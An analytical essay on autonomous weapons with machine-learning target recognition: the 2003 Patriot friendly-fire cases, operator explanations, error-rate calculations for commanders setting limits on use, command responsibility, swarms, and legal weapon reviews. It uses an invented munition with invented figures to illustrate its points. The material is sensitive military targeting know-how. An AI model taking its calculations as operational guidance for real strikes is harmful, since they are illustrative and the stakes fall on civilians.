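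Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the current rules. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review. In an October report by a congressional watchdog, covered in Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. One of the projects the watchdog surveyed was for target recognition.

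### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Friendly fire of the kind that worries Gallego happened twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq with Patriot, an American air defence system that did not depend on neural networks. Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies them using criteria such as speed and flight path. Engineers wrote those criteria, so someone with access to the software could have read exactly why it put an object in a given class.

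On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing its crew of two. According to a summary of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings, published by the British Ministry of Defence in 2004, the Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. They got no answer and, with about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence.

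The crew did not know how easily their system could mistake a friendly jet for a missile. Its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover those found anywhere in the world, but the board thought they should have been narrowed to the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on identifying false alarms. Their battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which cut it off from much of the wider air picture. The board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

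The lack of an IFF answer was weaker evidence than it seemed. A missile never answers, but neither does a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and the board thought the Tornado's had probably failed. To judge how strongly a missing answer suggested a missile, the crew needed to know how often friendly aircraft failed to answer. The operating envelope should include that error rate.

On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, there was no missile, and interference between Patriot radars had probably produced a false track. The crew had kept their launchers on standby. When they were ordered to bring the launchers to "ready", they did, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired without anyone ordering it to fire. If that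 account is right, the crew also misjudged what their own action would set off. The 2023 directive's example of an understandable interface addresses this sort of confusion.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its Patriot review in January 2005. It judged the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles, since eight of its nine engagements were confirmed successes and the other was a probable one. But it found that IFF had performed poorly and that the air defence system as a whole gave crews too little awareness of what was in the sky. It also criticised Patriot's operating philosophy of relying on a largely automatic system whose crews had learned to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with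 changes to software, displays and training.

A system can identify almost every aircraft correctly and still produce alerts that are often wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the period the board examined. If one sortie in 10,000 had produced a false missile track, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

A local explanation probably wouldn't have saved the Tornado. It would have been easy to produce because the criteria were explicit, and the display could have added "fast, descending, heading for this radar". But all of that was true of the Tornado, so the explanation would probably have made the threat more convincing. It would have helped only a crew member who already knew that a jet returning to base can fly like that, and such a person would hardly have needed it. A warning that a returning jet could meet the criteria, and a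 way to check the track against planned flights, would have been more useful.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, has written that operational tests exposed the misclassification problem before the war, and that the Army did not adequately address it in either the software or the training. Knowledge of the problem therefore did not reach the operators, who had a minute to use it.

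However, a second source provides independent confirmation only if it is not subject to the same fault as the first. If interference between Patriot radars caused the false track in April, agreement between two of those radars would have been weak evidence that the track was real.

### Whether operators should get local explanations

Patriot is an imperfect guide to neural networks because its criteria concerned the object itself, while a neural network may rely on other features of the image. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022) describes a system that recognised pictures of horses by their watermarks and copyright tags, an example much like the tank legend. If a heatmap highlights the churned mud beside a flagged object, the operator has a good reason not to approve the engagement.

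A local explanation can also show the operator what to check. If the heatmap highlights a long horizontal shape, the operator can zoom in to see whether it is a gun or the boom of an excavator. At the 2023 panel, Jurriaan van Diggelen, who researches military human-machine teams in the Netherlands, argued that users who cannot explain how a system reached its output are not properly engaged and may follow it blindly.

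The heatmap comes from the same picture and network as the flag, so it is not a second source. The town at dusk, where 43% of flags are right, shows how much this matters. Suppose heatmaps centre on the vehicle for 90% of correct flags and 80% of mistaken ones. The figures are close because many mistakes, like the excavator, come from the vehicle's shape. Suppose also that a scout on the ground reports "tank" for 90% of the armoured vehicles that the munition flags and 10% of the civilian ones. These figures, like those for the munition, are invented.

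| What the operator has | Chance that the object is an armoured vehicle |
|---|---|
| The flag alone | 43% |
| The flag, and a heatmap centred on the vehicle | 46% |
| The flag, and a heatmap centred elsewhere | 27% |
| The flag, and a scout who reports a tank | 87% |
| The flag, and a scout who reports no tank | 8% |

The calculation multiplies the odds of 3 to 4 by how much more often each piece of evidence occurs with armoured vehicles than with civilian ones. A heatmap centred on the vehicle occurs with 90% of armoured vehicles and 80% of civilian ones, so the odds become 3 × 0.9 to 4 × 0.8, or 2.7 to 3.2. A sensible-looking heatmap therefore barely changes the odds, while a strange one lowers them noticeably. An operator could reasonably abort because of a strange heatmap, but should not approve an engagement because of a sensible one.

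People may not follow that rule. In experiments that did not involve weapons, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

A heatmap is most useful when the picture is neither clear nor badly blurred, or when the operator has a dozen objects to look at and does not know where to start. In a clear picture, an operator who can see that the highlighted shape is a boom can probably see the excavator without any highlighting. In a badly blurred one, highlighting a shape does not make it easier to recognise. Mohan adds that one explanation can hide others. A network might classify a horse by its tail, its hooves or the background, and current methods cannot tell which of these matters to the user.

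Explanations also add to an operator's work. Mohan reports that evaluations of an explainable AI research programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found that the mental effort of interpreting explanations can make users perform worse. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, similarly warn that too much detail from robots in nuclear plants could delay an operator's own decision at a critical moment. They propose a design but did not test it with operators.

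Their design does suggest a kind of explanation that would suit an operator. In their example, a rover turns away from its planned route, and its operator asks why. The answer is that the rover detected an obstacle ahead and has a rule against collisions, and it could come with a picture of the obstacle for the operator to check. This answer comes from a record of the rules the rover followed and does not cover how a neural network might have recognised the obstacle. The munition could likewise explain why it broke off a dive in a few words, such as "vehicle left search area" or "link lost". Operators need this feedback on system status anyway.

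On balance, the case for showing operators a local explanation of each flag is weak when they have only seconds, but stronger in training. A crew that has spent an afternoon looking at heatmaps of the classifier's mistakes will remember that it confuses booms with guns, and can use that knowledge later without reading anything. A force that still wants heatmaps on the screen should first test, under realistic time pressure, whether they help crews reject more mistaken flags.

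### Staff who use decision-support systems

Someone who uses a decision-support system to choose tomorrow's targets may have hours to decide. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher on the same panel, said it makes a significant difference whether a user has one, three or five hours. With that much time, they can check what a recommendation is based on.

Suppose the software recommends striking a building as an enemy headquarters, based on phone signals from three days ago, a satellite picture from last spring, and an informant's report of unknown date. The operator needs to see the source and date of each item, because each can be wrong for a different reason. For example, the headquarters may have moved since the spring, and the building may now be a clinic. Old data has been an issue in the debate over the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The operator also needs to know whether the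 items are independent, since the informant may have prompted the search for phone signals.

A local explanation is more useful here than on the operator's screen. If it shows that the building would drop from third to fortieth on the list without the phone signals, the user knows to check those signals first and has time to ask an analyst about them. The explanation leads the user to something they can verify independently, though it still adds no evidence about the building.

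Van Diggelen also suggested to the panel that a system could set out the pros and cons of several courses of action, instead of presenting only the highest-scoring one, to help users stay critical. Another panellist, Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, described efforts to make systems warn users when their output may be less reliable. He also distinguished software that detects objects from software that suggests actions. People later in the process have a chance to catch a mistaken detection, but fewer people can catch a mistaken suggestion to strike before it is carried out. These are expert opinions, not trial results, though they fit what happened with Patriot.

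Extra time helps less as the number of proposed targets grows. An officer with three hours and one proposed target can follow up every source. With 60 targets, the officer has three minutes for each, which is not much more than the Patriot crew had.

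## What a commander needs to set limits on use

The commander decides where and when the munition flies, and in which mode. Those decisions are already made when an operator has thirty seconds to judge a flag. Suppose intelligence reports place five enemy armoured vehicles in a farming district around a small town, and the commander has until the next morning to plan an attack.

*Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the campaign group Article 36, contrasts weapons that apply force to a "what" with attacks in which a commander has specified "where and when". The munition has already been trained on what to strike when the commander receives it, and the commander can hardly change that. Limits on use give the commander back some control over where and when it applies force.

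### Reading limits off an envelope entry

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, groups these limits into controls on the weapon (its targets, and how long and how widely it operates), controls on its surroundings (mainly keeping civilians away), and human supervision. For the invented munition, these limits amount to seven decisions.

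| Decision | What the envelope entry offers | What the commander might order |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Flags 0.5% of civilian vehicles in open country and 4% in town; confuses tracked excavators with tanks | Farmland only, leaving out the town and the quarry |
| Duration | Rates for one pass, by day | One pass over each field, finishing well before dusk |
| Target types | Rates for armoured vehicles only | Armoured vehicles, and no trucks even if soldiers are using them |
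| Number of engagements | Expected right and wrong flags | Two munitions at most |
| Weather and light | Clear air and dry ground; haze as a warning sign | No launch in haze or after rain |
| Supervision | How often crews reject wrong flags, if anyone has tested it | Confirm mode, with an automatic abort if the link fails |
| Whether to use it at all | All of these figures, beside the same figures for another weapon | This munition, another weapon or no attack |

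The entry covers open country by day and a town at dusk, but not a town by day. The testers changed the terrain and the light together, so nobody can tell which caused the drop in performance. A commander who wants to attack in the town at noon has no figures for those conditions. The dusk figures probably understate the weapon's performance at noon, but only a test would confirm this.

An envelope therefore needs to divide the conditions of use fairly narrowly. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) divides military uses of AI into 75 contexts by combining five domains, five types of operation and three levels of conflict. These contexts may help in applying general principles, but they are too broad for setting limits. In a high-intensity war, an attack across farmland by day and an attack on a town at dusk would both count as offensive land operations.

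The commander can narrow the target types but should not widen them. No test can give a useful error rate for "trucks carrying soldiers" if trucks carrying civilians look the same. The ICRC makes this point about utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, because fleeing civilians may be driving similar ones. It wants autonomous weapons restricted to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

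### Counting right and wrong flags

The district has about 200 civilian vehicles, twice as many as the area in the operator's example. The table shows what the munition would flag, on average, if it passed once over every vehicle.

| Area and time | Civilian vehicles | Armoured vehicles | Wrong flags | Right flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland by day | 200 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 18% |
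| Town at dusk | 200 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| Smaller area of farmland by day | 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 1% |
| Farmland by day, after the tanks have left | 200 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The classifier is equally accurate in all three farmland rows. The share of flags that are wrong rises from 1% to 100% only because the mix of vehicles changes.

The general rule is:

wrong flags per right flag = (civilian vehicles ÷ armoured vehicles) × (rate of flagging civilian vehicles ÷ rate of flagging armoured ones)

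By day in open country, the second fraction is 0.005 ÷ 0.9, or 1/180, so there are as many wrong flags as right ones only when civilian vehicles outnumber armoured ones by 180 to 1. In the town at dusk, the fraction is 0.04 ÷ 0.6, or 1/15, so this happens at a ratio of only 15 to 1.

A commander can use the rule to choose an area by starting from the share of wrong flags they will accept. Suppose they accept one in 20, a figure they choose themselves rather than take from the envelope. By day, the area may then hold up to about nine civilian vehicles for every tank, or 47 around the five tanks. At dusk, an area in the town would have to hold fewer civilian vehicles than tanks, which in practice rules the town out.

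Shrinking the area helps only if the tanks stay inside it. If just one of the five is in the smaller area, about 5% of flags there will be wrong instead of 1%. Old intelligence about the tanks can increase the share of wrong flags as much as a poor classifier can. A cautious commander would also plan with the 95% bounds instead of the measured rates, which raises the expected share of wrong flags from 18% to 28% in the farmland and from 73% to 85% in the town.

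Duration is harder to limit because the entry gives rates for one pass, while a loitering munition circles over the same vehicles repeatedly. Ten daytime passes over the 200 civilian vehicles will flag about one of them if the classifier makes the same errors on every pass, but about ten if each pass is a fresh chance of error. The actual number is somewhere in between, and finding it would require testing repeated passes. New traffic also adds to the number flagged. If 100 more civilian vehicles enter the district every hour, the munition could encounter 500 in three hours and flag 2.5 of them, even with one pass over each.

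Each munition can strike only once, so limiting the number launched also limits the harm. In the town at dusk, two munitions in automatic mode would hit about 1.5 civilian vehicles, while a force with enough munitions to strike everything the system flags would hit eight. The limit does not make any single strike more likely to hit the right target.

Supervision reduces wrong strikes, though perhaps not enough. Suppose that in tests operators rejected 80% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones. In the farmland by day, they would approve 0.2 wrong flags for about 4 right ones. In the town at dusk, they would approve 1.6 wrong flags for 2.7 right ones, so 37% of strikes would hit civilian vehicles. That estimate is optimistic, because operators also see less at dusk.

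### Why explanations of single flags don't help here

None of these calculations uses a local explanation, such as a heatmap. A heatmap explains one flag after the munition has found something. The commander has to decide before launch, and needs error rates and a count of what is in the area. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* similarly separates understanding the weapon from understanding the environment it will operate in. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* takes a similar approach, interpreting a commander's duty of "appropriate care", from an international political declaration, to mean that decisions should draw on the system's function, training on the system, knowledge of the target and environment, and the law.

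A confidence score can easily take the place of these figures. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, describes a commander with ninety seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has never met the people who built the intelligence on the target. The article argues that published Australian doctrine has no standard for this situation, and suggests drills that units could try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the score, the model's name and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike.

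A drill like this would catch some mistakes, such as an out-of-date model, but it leaves out how often the model is wrong in these conditions and how many civilian objects it is choosing among. Without those two figures, a commander who sees a score of 0.94 cannot rule out that most of the model's recommendations are wrong. Another of the article's drills is better on this point, because the legal officer asks whether the commander could identify the target as lawful without the AI.

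Whether to use the munition at all depends on how it compares with the alternative, which can also lead to mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but opposes letting machines decide whether to fire in close ground combat.

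Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and attributes the difference to human judgement. The vehicle counts suggest a simpler reason for roughly the same limit, which is that a classifier has less to mistake for a target at sea. Armed forces already follow this pattern to some extent, with landmines the obvious exception. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene.

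### Relying on the weapon's approval

Commanders cannot repeat the tests themselves, so they have to trust the people who approved the weapon. Boothby, in the Lieber Institute article on black-box systems, thinks the law allows this because the state is responsible for deciding whether the weapons it acquires are lawful. A commander may therefore assume that an issued weapon complies with the law, but only within the limits in the weapon review or the "concept of use", a document describing how the force intends to use the weapon. Boothby extends this to issued systems whose outputs nobody can explain, so the commander may assume that a system's opacity does not make it unlawful to use within those limits.

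This division of labour is sensible, because a commander with one night to plan cannot fly 2,000 more passes over civilian vehicles and would learn little from the network's weights. But the assumption covers the weapon, not the attack. Even if the approval allowed use in towns, it would not make an attack lawful when 73% of flags are likely to be wrong. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, note that people can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits on use usually matter far more.

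The assumption is also weaker when conditions change gradually. Boothby writes that a change in the intended circumstances or manner of use calls for new legal advice. That works for a clear change, such as moving from farmland to a town, but gradual changes are harder to spot. Rain may turn dry ground to mud, or refugees may start using a farm track, without anyone deciding to use the weapon differently. The Department of Defense requires officials to verify, before fielding most new autonomous weapons, that a monitoring regime is in place to detect changes in the environment, the data and how forces use the system. A commander in the field needs a quicker way to notice such changes.

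A commander can use the envelope to set a stopping rule. In the farmland by day, the munition is expected to wrongly flag about one civilian vehicle per sweep. If the entry still applies and errors are independent, there is about an 8% chance of three or more wrong flags in one sweep, and about a 2% chance of four or more. The commander could order the crew to stop and report after the fourth wrong flag in a sweep. This rule works even if nobody knows why the munition is making mistakes, but the crew must recognise and record wrong flags, which they can do in confirm mode. In automatic mode without a data link, the commander would learn of a wrong flag only after the strike, if at all.

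A commander who has seen such failures can no longer simply rely on the approval, because the failures are evidence that the test results behind it do not hold here. Boothby asks what the legal implications would be for a commander who authorises a mission with a system judged less than fully trustworthy, but does not settle the question. After such failures, a commander should at least report them, tighten the limits and seek legal advice before the next launch.

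The US directive on autonomy in weapons requires the armed services to make sure that commanders, as well as operators, understand a system's limitations. It also requires the heads of the major commands to use these weapons in ways consistent with their testing, training and approval.

For any of this to work, the limits have to reach the commander in a usable form, and one way is through the conditions a reviewer attaches. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that reviews can help inform commanders about how to use AI lawfully. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* likewise treats findings about reliability more as guides to where people may use a weapon than as verdicts on the weapon. A commander planning the attack on the district would get little help from "Approved for use against armoured vehicles" and much more from "Approved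 by day, in open country, with no more than nine civilian vehicles per expected target".

### Command responsibility

Commanders answer directly for their own orders, including an order to launch the munition over the town. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, they are also liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

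Treaties differ in how they word the knowledge required for command responsibility. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I covers superiors who knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, uses the phrase "should have known". *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) summarises Article 87 of the Protocol as requiring commanders to make sure that subordinates know their legal obligations and to take the steps needed to prevent violations.

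Courts have differed on whether commanders must seek out information such as a munition's failure reports. In the Čelebići case (2001), the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that superiors are liable only if information that put them on notice was available to them, and that failing to look for it is not an offence in itself. In the Bemba case (2009), a pre-trial chamber of the International Criminal Court interpreted "should have known" more strictly, as a duty to make active efforts to find out. A commander who was never sent the failure reports might therefore escape liability under the Čelebići standard, but a court applying the Bemba standard could ask why the commander had not requested them.

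Both standards concern what people do. The munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) point out that people still program and deploy autonomous cyber weapons and can supervise them, so any crime has to be theirs. If the event records show that one operator approved 60 flags in a row, taking two seconds over each, that should alert a commander to the operator's behavior.

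If an unforeseen classifier error causes the munition to hit a bus, and everyone followed the procedures, there may be no crime for which the commander could be responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. Opacity makes such cases more likely, but the envelope makes them less likely because a commander who has read that the classifier flags tracked excavators cannot credibly claim surprise when the munition hits one.

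The knowledge the doctrine presupposes is therefore mostly about conduct and results. A commander needs to know that the munition keeps flagging excavators and that the crew keep approving them, but not that a group of units in the network responds to long horizontal shapes. The reports must, however, use terms the commander understands. "Half of yesterday's flags were farm machinery" puts a commander on notice much more clearly than "distribution shift detected".

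*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British training case made with Dstl, reaches a similar view. It describes a hypothetical system that recommends a strike based on flawed data about civilian movements. The case holds the commander ultimately accountable, but suggests that the commander might have reconsidered if the system had stressed the data's limits. It also calls for a clear rationale with each recommendation. Here, though, a rationale might have repeated the flawed data, while a warning about the data would have prompted the commander to check them.

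The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on a draft US defence bill that would explicitly tie responsibility to design. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, completed in June 2026, would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A commander would need to know a system's error rates to exercise that responsibility meaningfully.

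### What a commander has to foresee

The ICRC sees a more basic difficulty, which is that proportionality is hard to judge at activation, when the user does not yet know what the weapon will strike, where or when. In its view, an attack is indiscriminate if the people using the weapon cannot sufficiently "understand, predict and explain" its effects in the circumstances.

How far this argument applies depends on what the commander must foresee. The commander can foresee the totals, which in the farmland by day are one wrong flag and four or five right ones, but not which civilian vehicle the munition will flag. An artillery commander is in a partly similar position, because nobody knows exactly where each shell will land. But the shells land around a chosen point, whose surroundings the commander can examine, while the munition's mistakes can happen anywhere in the search area.

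Averages can also hide the outcome that matters most. Suppose that two of the 200 civilian vehicles are buses with 40 passengers each, and that the munition is as likely to flag a bus as a car. There is about a 1% chance that it will flag one of the buses. That averages 0.4 passengers at risk per mission, a figure that doesn't show that a single mission could endanger 40 people. The commander needs to know about the buses as well as the average, because one option is to wait until they have left.

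Neither a weapon with an error rate above zero nor a soldier with a rifle could literally meet the ICRC's requirement that every possible strike be lawful. Elsewhere the ICRC gives a more workable test, under which activating a weapon is indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected" to trigger a strike. The envelope can help a commander judge this. The chance of at least one wrong flag is 5% in the smaller area of farmland, 63% in the whole district by day, and over 99.9% in the town at dusk. The ICRC does not set a percentage, but on any ordinary reading, using automatic mode in the town or in the whole district by day fails the test. Whether using it in the smaller area passes is arguable.

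When the munition mistakes a bus for a tank, distinction and the duty to verify targets may be more directly relevant than proportionality, because the bus is the target. Proportionality limits incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target, such as injuries to people standing near a tank.

The ICRC and some states also disagree over how to divide the operation into attacks. The ICRC counts each engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack. Some states instead assess military advantage across an attack as a whole, which makes it easier to weigh the destruction of four tanks against harm to civilians near one of them. SIPRI (2023) describes a related dispute over whether a class of targets is specific enough to satisfy the rule that an attacker must direct a weapon at a "specific military objective". If it is not, an order to attack "armoured vehicles in this district"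 could be unlawful however low the weapon's error rates are.

Most of what the ICRC wants users to understand is closer to the envelope than to a model-level explanation, though the word "explain" in its test might suggest the latter. Users need to understand how weather, daylight, malfunctions and enemy deception affect the weapon, just as users of laser-guided munitions need to know that smoke can defeat the munitions. The ICRC also wants users to understand the target profile, but the munition's network has no written one and in practice treats anything that scores above 0.80 as an "armoured vehicle".

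The best substitute is a list of the objects the testers tried and their scores, which the commander's staff can compare with what is in the area. Suppose it is harvest time and there are 40 combine harvesters in the fields. The test team never flew over one, so the envelope has no data on them. If engineers have found that tracks and long horizontal shapes raise the score, the staff have good reason to worry about harvesters with tracks and unloading arms, and can exclude those fields or ask for a test. A general explanation like this could change a commander's decision, and there is time to use it, although tests on harvesters would be better.

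### Swarms and linked systems

A commander may have dozens of munitions that share information and divide up targets among themselves. Suppose a tasking program controls twelve of them and, to avoid wasting munitions, lowers the threshold for flagging a target from 0.80 to 0.60 for any that is running out of battery. The munitions strike the tanks early in the mission, but later the remaining ones start flagging farm machinery at a threshold that nobody tested. Each munition and the tasking program are working as designed, and the commander could not have predicted the problem from the single-munition envelope.

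The ICRC notes that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that does not follow obviously from how the individual members behave. Users would have to rely on probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. It concludes that such swarms are likely to be indiscriminate by nature if they use machine learning.

A commander relies on probabilities even for a single munition, so the stronger objection is that nobody may have measured them for the group. Boothby asks whether linking AI systems could make the combined output impossible to explain even if people could explain each part. A commander more urgently needs to know whether anyone has tested the combination. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would be a reason to give the chain its own envelope.

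Until such an envelope exists, the commander can limit how far the munitions interact. If each munition has its own field, a fixed threshold and no shared data, the single-munition rates still apply, and the expected wrong flags add up across the group. If the munitions have to work together, testers should try the group at roughly the size the commander plans to use and with the same tasking program. Without those tests, the safest limit is to use the swarm only where no civilian or friendly vehicles are expected, so that even with a very high error rate it would have few of them to hit by mistake.

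## What a legal reviewer must establish before a weapon is fielded

A commander can rely on the munition's approval only because someone has already decided that the state may lawfully field it, and on what terms. Article 36 gives this duty to the state without naming an office. Buchan thinks a state may use a standing committee, a committee formed for one weapon, or a single defence official. The ICRC interprets Article 36 more strictly, as implying a standing mechanism for reviewing new weapons. There is evidence of reviews in fewer than 20 countries, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites.

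Buchan expects reviewers to understand the technology well enough to follow its training and test results, though they do not have to be engineers. In principle, a commander with a legal adviser could carry out a review, but Buchan doubts this would work for AI, because they would probably lack the technical knowledge and have no experts at hand.

The duty to review covers more than munitions. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence, including its sensors and software, as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. Buchan also counts Lavender and Gospel, Israeli programs that suggest people and buildings as targets, as "means of warfare" even though people make the final decision, but excludes software for navigation or mapping terrain. The difference between a weapon system and a means of warfare matters in the United States, which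 reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Under that policy, the munition's classifier would need a review as part of the munition, but might not need one if it were a separate program that recommended targets to staff.

Reviews should start early and become more thorough. Buchan accepts a light review while a state is only studying a weapon and expects a more intensive one during development. The review before entry into service can be shorter if the earlier ones went well.

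### Four legal questions

| Legal question | What would settle it for a learned system |
|---|---|
| Does a specific rule ban the weapon? | What the warhead does, and what sets it off |
| Is the weapon indiscriminate by nature? | Whether it can tell targets from civilian objects in at least one realistic setting, and whether its users can confine and stop it |
| Can the force use it lawfully in the circumstances it plans for? | Error rates in those circumstances, and the mix of military and civilian objects there |
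| Under what conditions? | Where the error rates get worse, and whether a commander can recognise those situations in time |

Bans on specific weapons mostly concern how they injure people. The ICRC's list includes poison, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, and fragments that X-rays cannot detect. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a law article on opaque AI, gives the example of a machine that fires poison darts. The darts make the machine unlawful, and it would not be unlawful if the same AI fired ordinary bullets. Software can matter when it changes what sets the weapon off. If an update let a munition land and wait for a vehicle to pass, the rules on landmines might apply.

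Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano note in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that no treaty or customary rule bans military AI as such. That could change. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, according to a transcript from the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey said in a UN session that it was joining the consensus on the understanding that these elements create no new legal obligations. In November, countries agreed to work towards regulation, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The ICRC notes that some states already let reviewers consider likely changes in the law, to avoid buying a weapon that may soon be illegal.

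A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this test to the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket that Serb forces had fired at Zagreb from so far away that it scattered too widely to hit a specific target. For the munition, the daytime figures from open country are good evidence that its users can direct it at tanks. Limiting its effects is a separate requirement, and a better classifier would not help meet it if the munition drifted out of its search area whenever the link failed.

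*Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) reports that many experts, including some at the US Department of Defense, do not consider a weapon unlawful in itself if it has some lawful uses. But those must be uses the force intends. A state that bought the munition only for street fighting could not rely on results from farmland.

The hardest question is usually whether the force can use the weapon lawfully as planned. Someone reviewing an artillery shell could largely leave distinction and proportionality to the commander who fires it. Vestner and Borgesano think the review should cover these rules when a system makes the targeting assessments itself, as the munition does in automatic mode. In confirm mode, the reviewer would also want to know how often operators catch the munition's mistakes.

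The law gives no maximum error rate. One proposal would require a machine to do at least as well as a trained person. Suppose that trained observers with the same pictures wrongly select 1% of civilian vehicles as targets in open country by day and 3% in the town at dusk. The munition, with error rates of 0.5% and 4%, would pass in open country and fail in the town. Matching human performance is a reasonable minimum, but the human standard is vague, since lawyers express it in terms such as "reasonable belief". *Algorithmic fog of war* urges states to consider a numerical standard. Until they agree on one, reviewers have to choose a figure and justify it.

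Finally, the reviewer must decide what conditions to attach to the weapon's use. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in conditions where it distinguishes well. A commander could check the weather and the speed, but could not apply a condition such as "only where the scene resembles the training data".

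The ICRC notes that reviewers can require changes to a weapon before approving it, which is sometimes safer than writing a rule. For example, software that disables automatic mode after sunset will still work if a tired crew forgets the checklist.

### The argument that an opaque system cannot pass

Some lawyers doubt that test results could ever be enough for a system whose outputs nobody can explain. Their argument has five steps:

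1. A state may field a weapon only if people can direct it at military objectives and limit its effects.
2. To establish this, the reviewer must foresee how the weapon will behave in battle.
3. A battle will include conditions that no test covered.
4. Without an explanation of the model, nobody can foresee what it will do in those conditions.
5. The reviewer therefore cannot approve the weapon.

*Algorithmic fog of war* gives the fullest version of this argument. It treats a weapon as unlawful if there is "more than a remote possibility" of it behaving unforeseeably, and holds that testers cannot list every scenario in which a complex system may fail. Its introduction calls fully opaque AI inconsistent with states' obligations, but its closing remarks say only that "an argument could be made" for that view. It also concedes that no rule of humanitarian law explicitly prohibits opaque AI,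 that the law does not require perfect accuracy, and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon illegal.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja come close to the fourth step. They write that the lack of an explanation can make it "difficult (if not impossible)" to assess a system's reliability and foresee the consequences of using it, but they do not conclude that such a system must fail its review.

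Salmanowitz makes the weaker claim that explanations would show the limits of a weapon's ability to tell civilians from combatants, though they would not improve that ability. The debate could then move from whether anyone can predict the weapon's behaviour to whether the weapon is accurate enough. This makes explanations valuable to a reviewer but does not make them a legal requirement.

Buchan takes a middle position. Test results may show that a weapon distinguishes well between combatants and civilians, but without a sound technical explanation this "may be more luck than judgement". Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to restrict the weapon to defensive use or stable surroundings, or require direct human control. The reviewer would refuse the weapon only where such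 limits are impossible or inadequate.

### The reply that reviews have always judged tested behaviour

The main reply is that reviewers have always approved weapons on the basis of performance. The ICRC asks them to consider the targeting mechanism's accuracy, reliability and failure rates, and the area the weapon covers. The tribunal judged the Orkan by where its rockets could land. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) likewise describes reviews as a way to restrict systems when they cannot "predictably and reliably comply" with the law. On this view, 2,000 daytime passes over civilian vehicles are a better guide to what the munition will do by day in similar fields than any account of its network.

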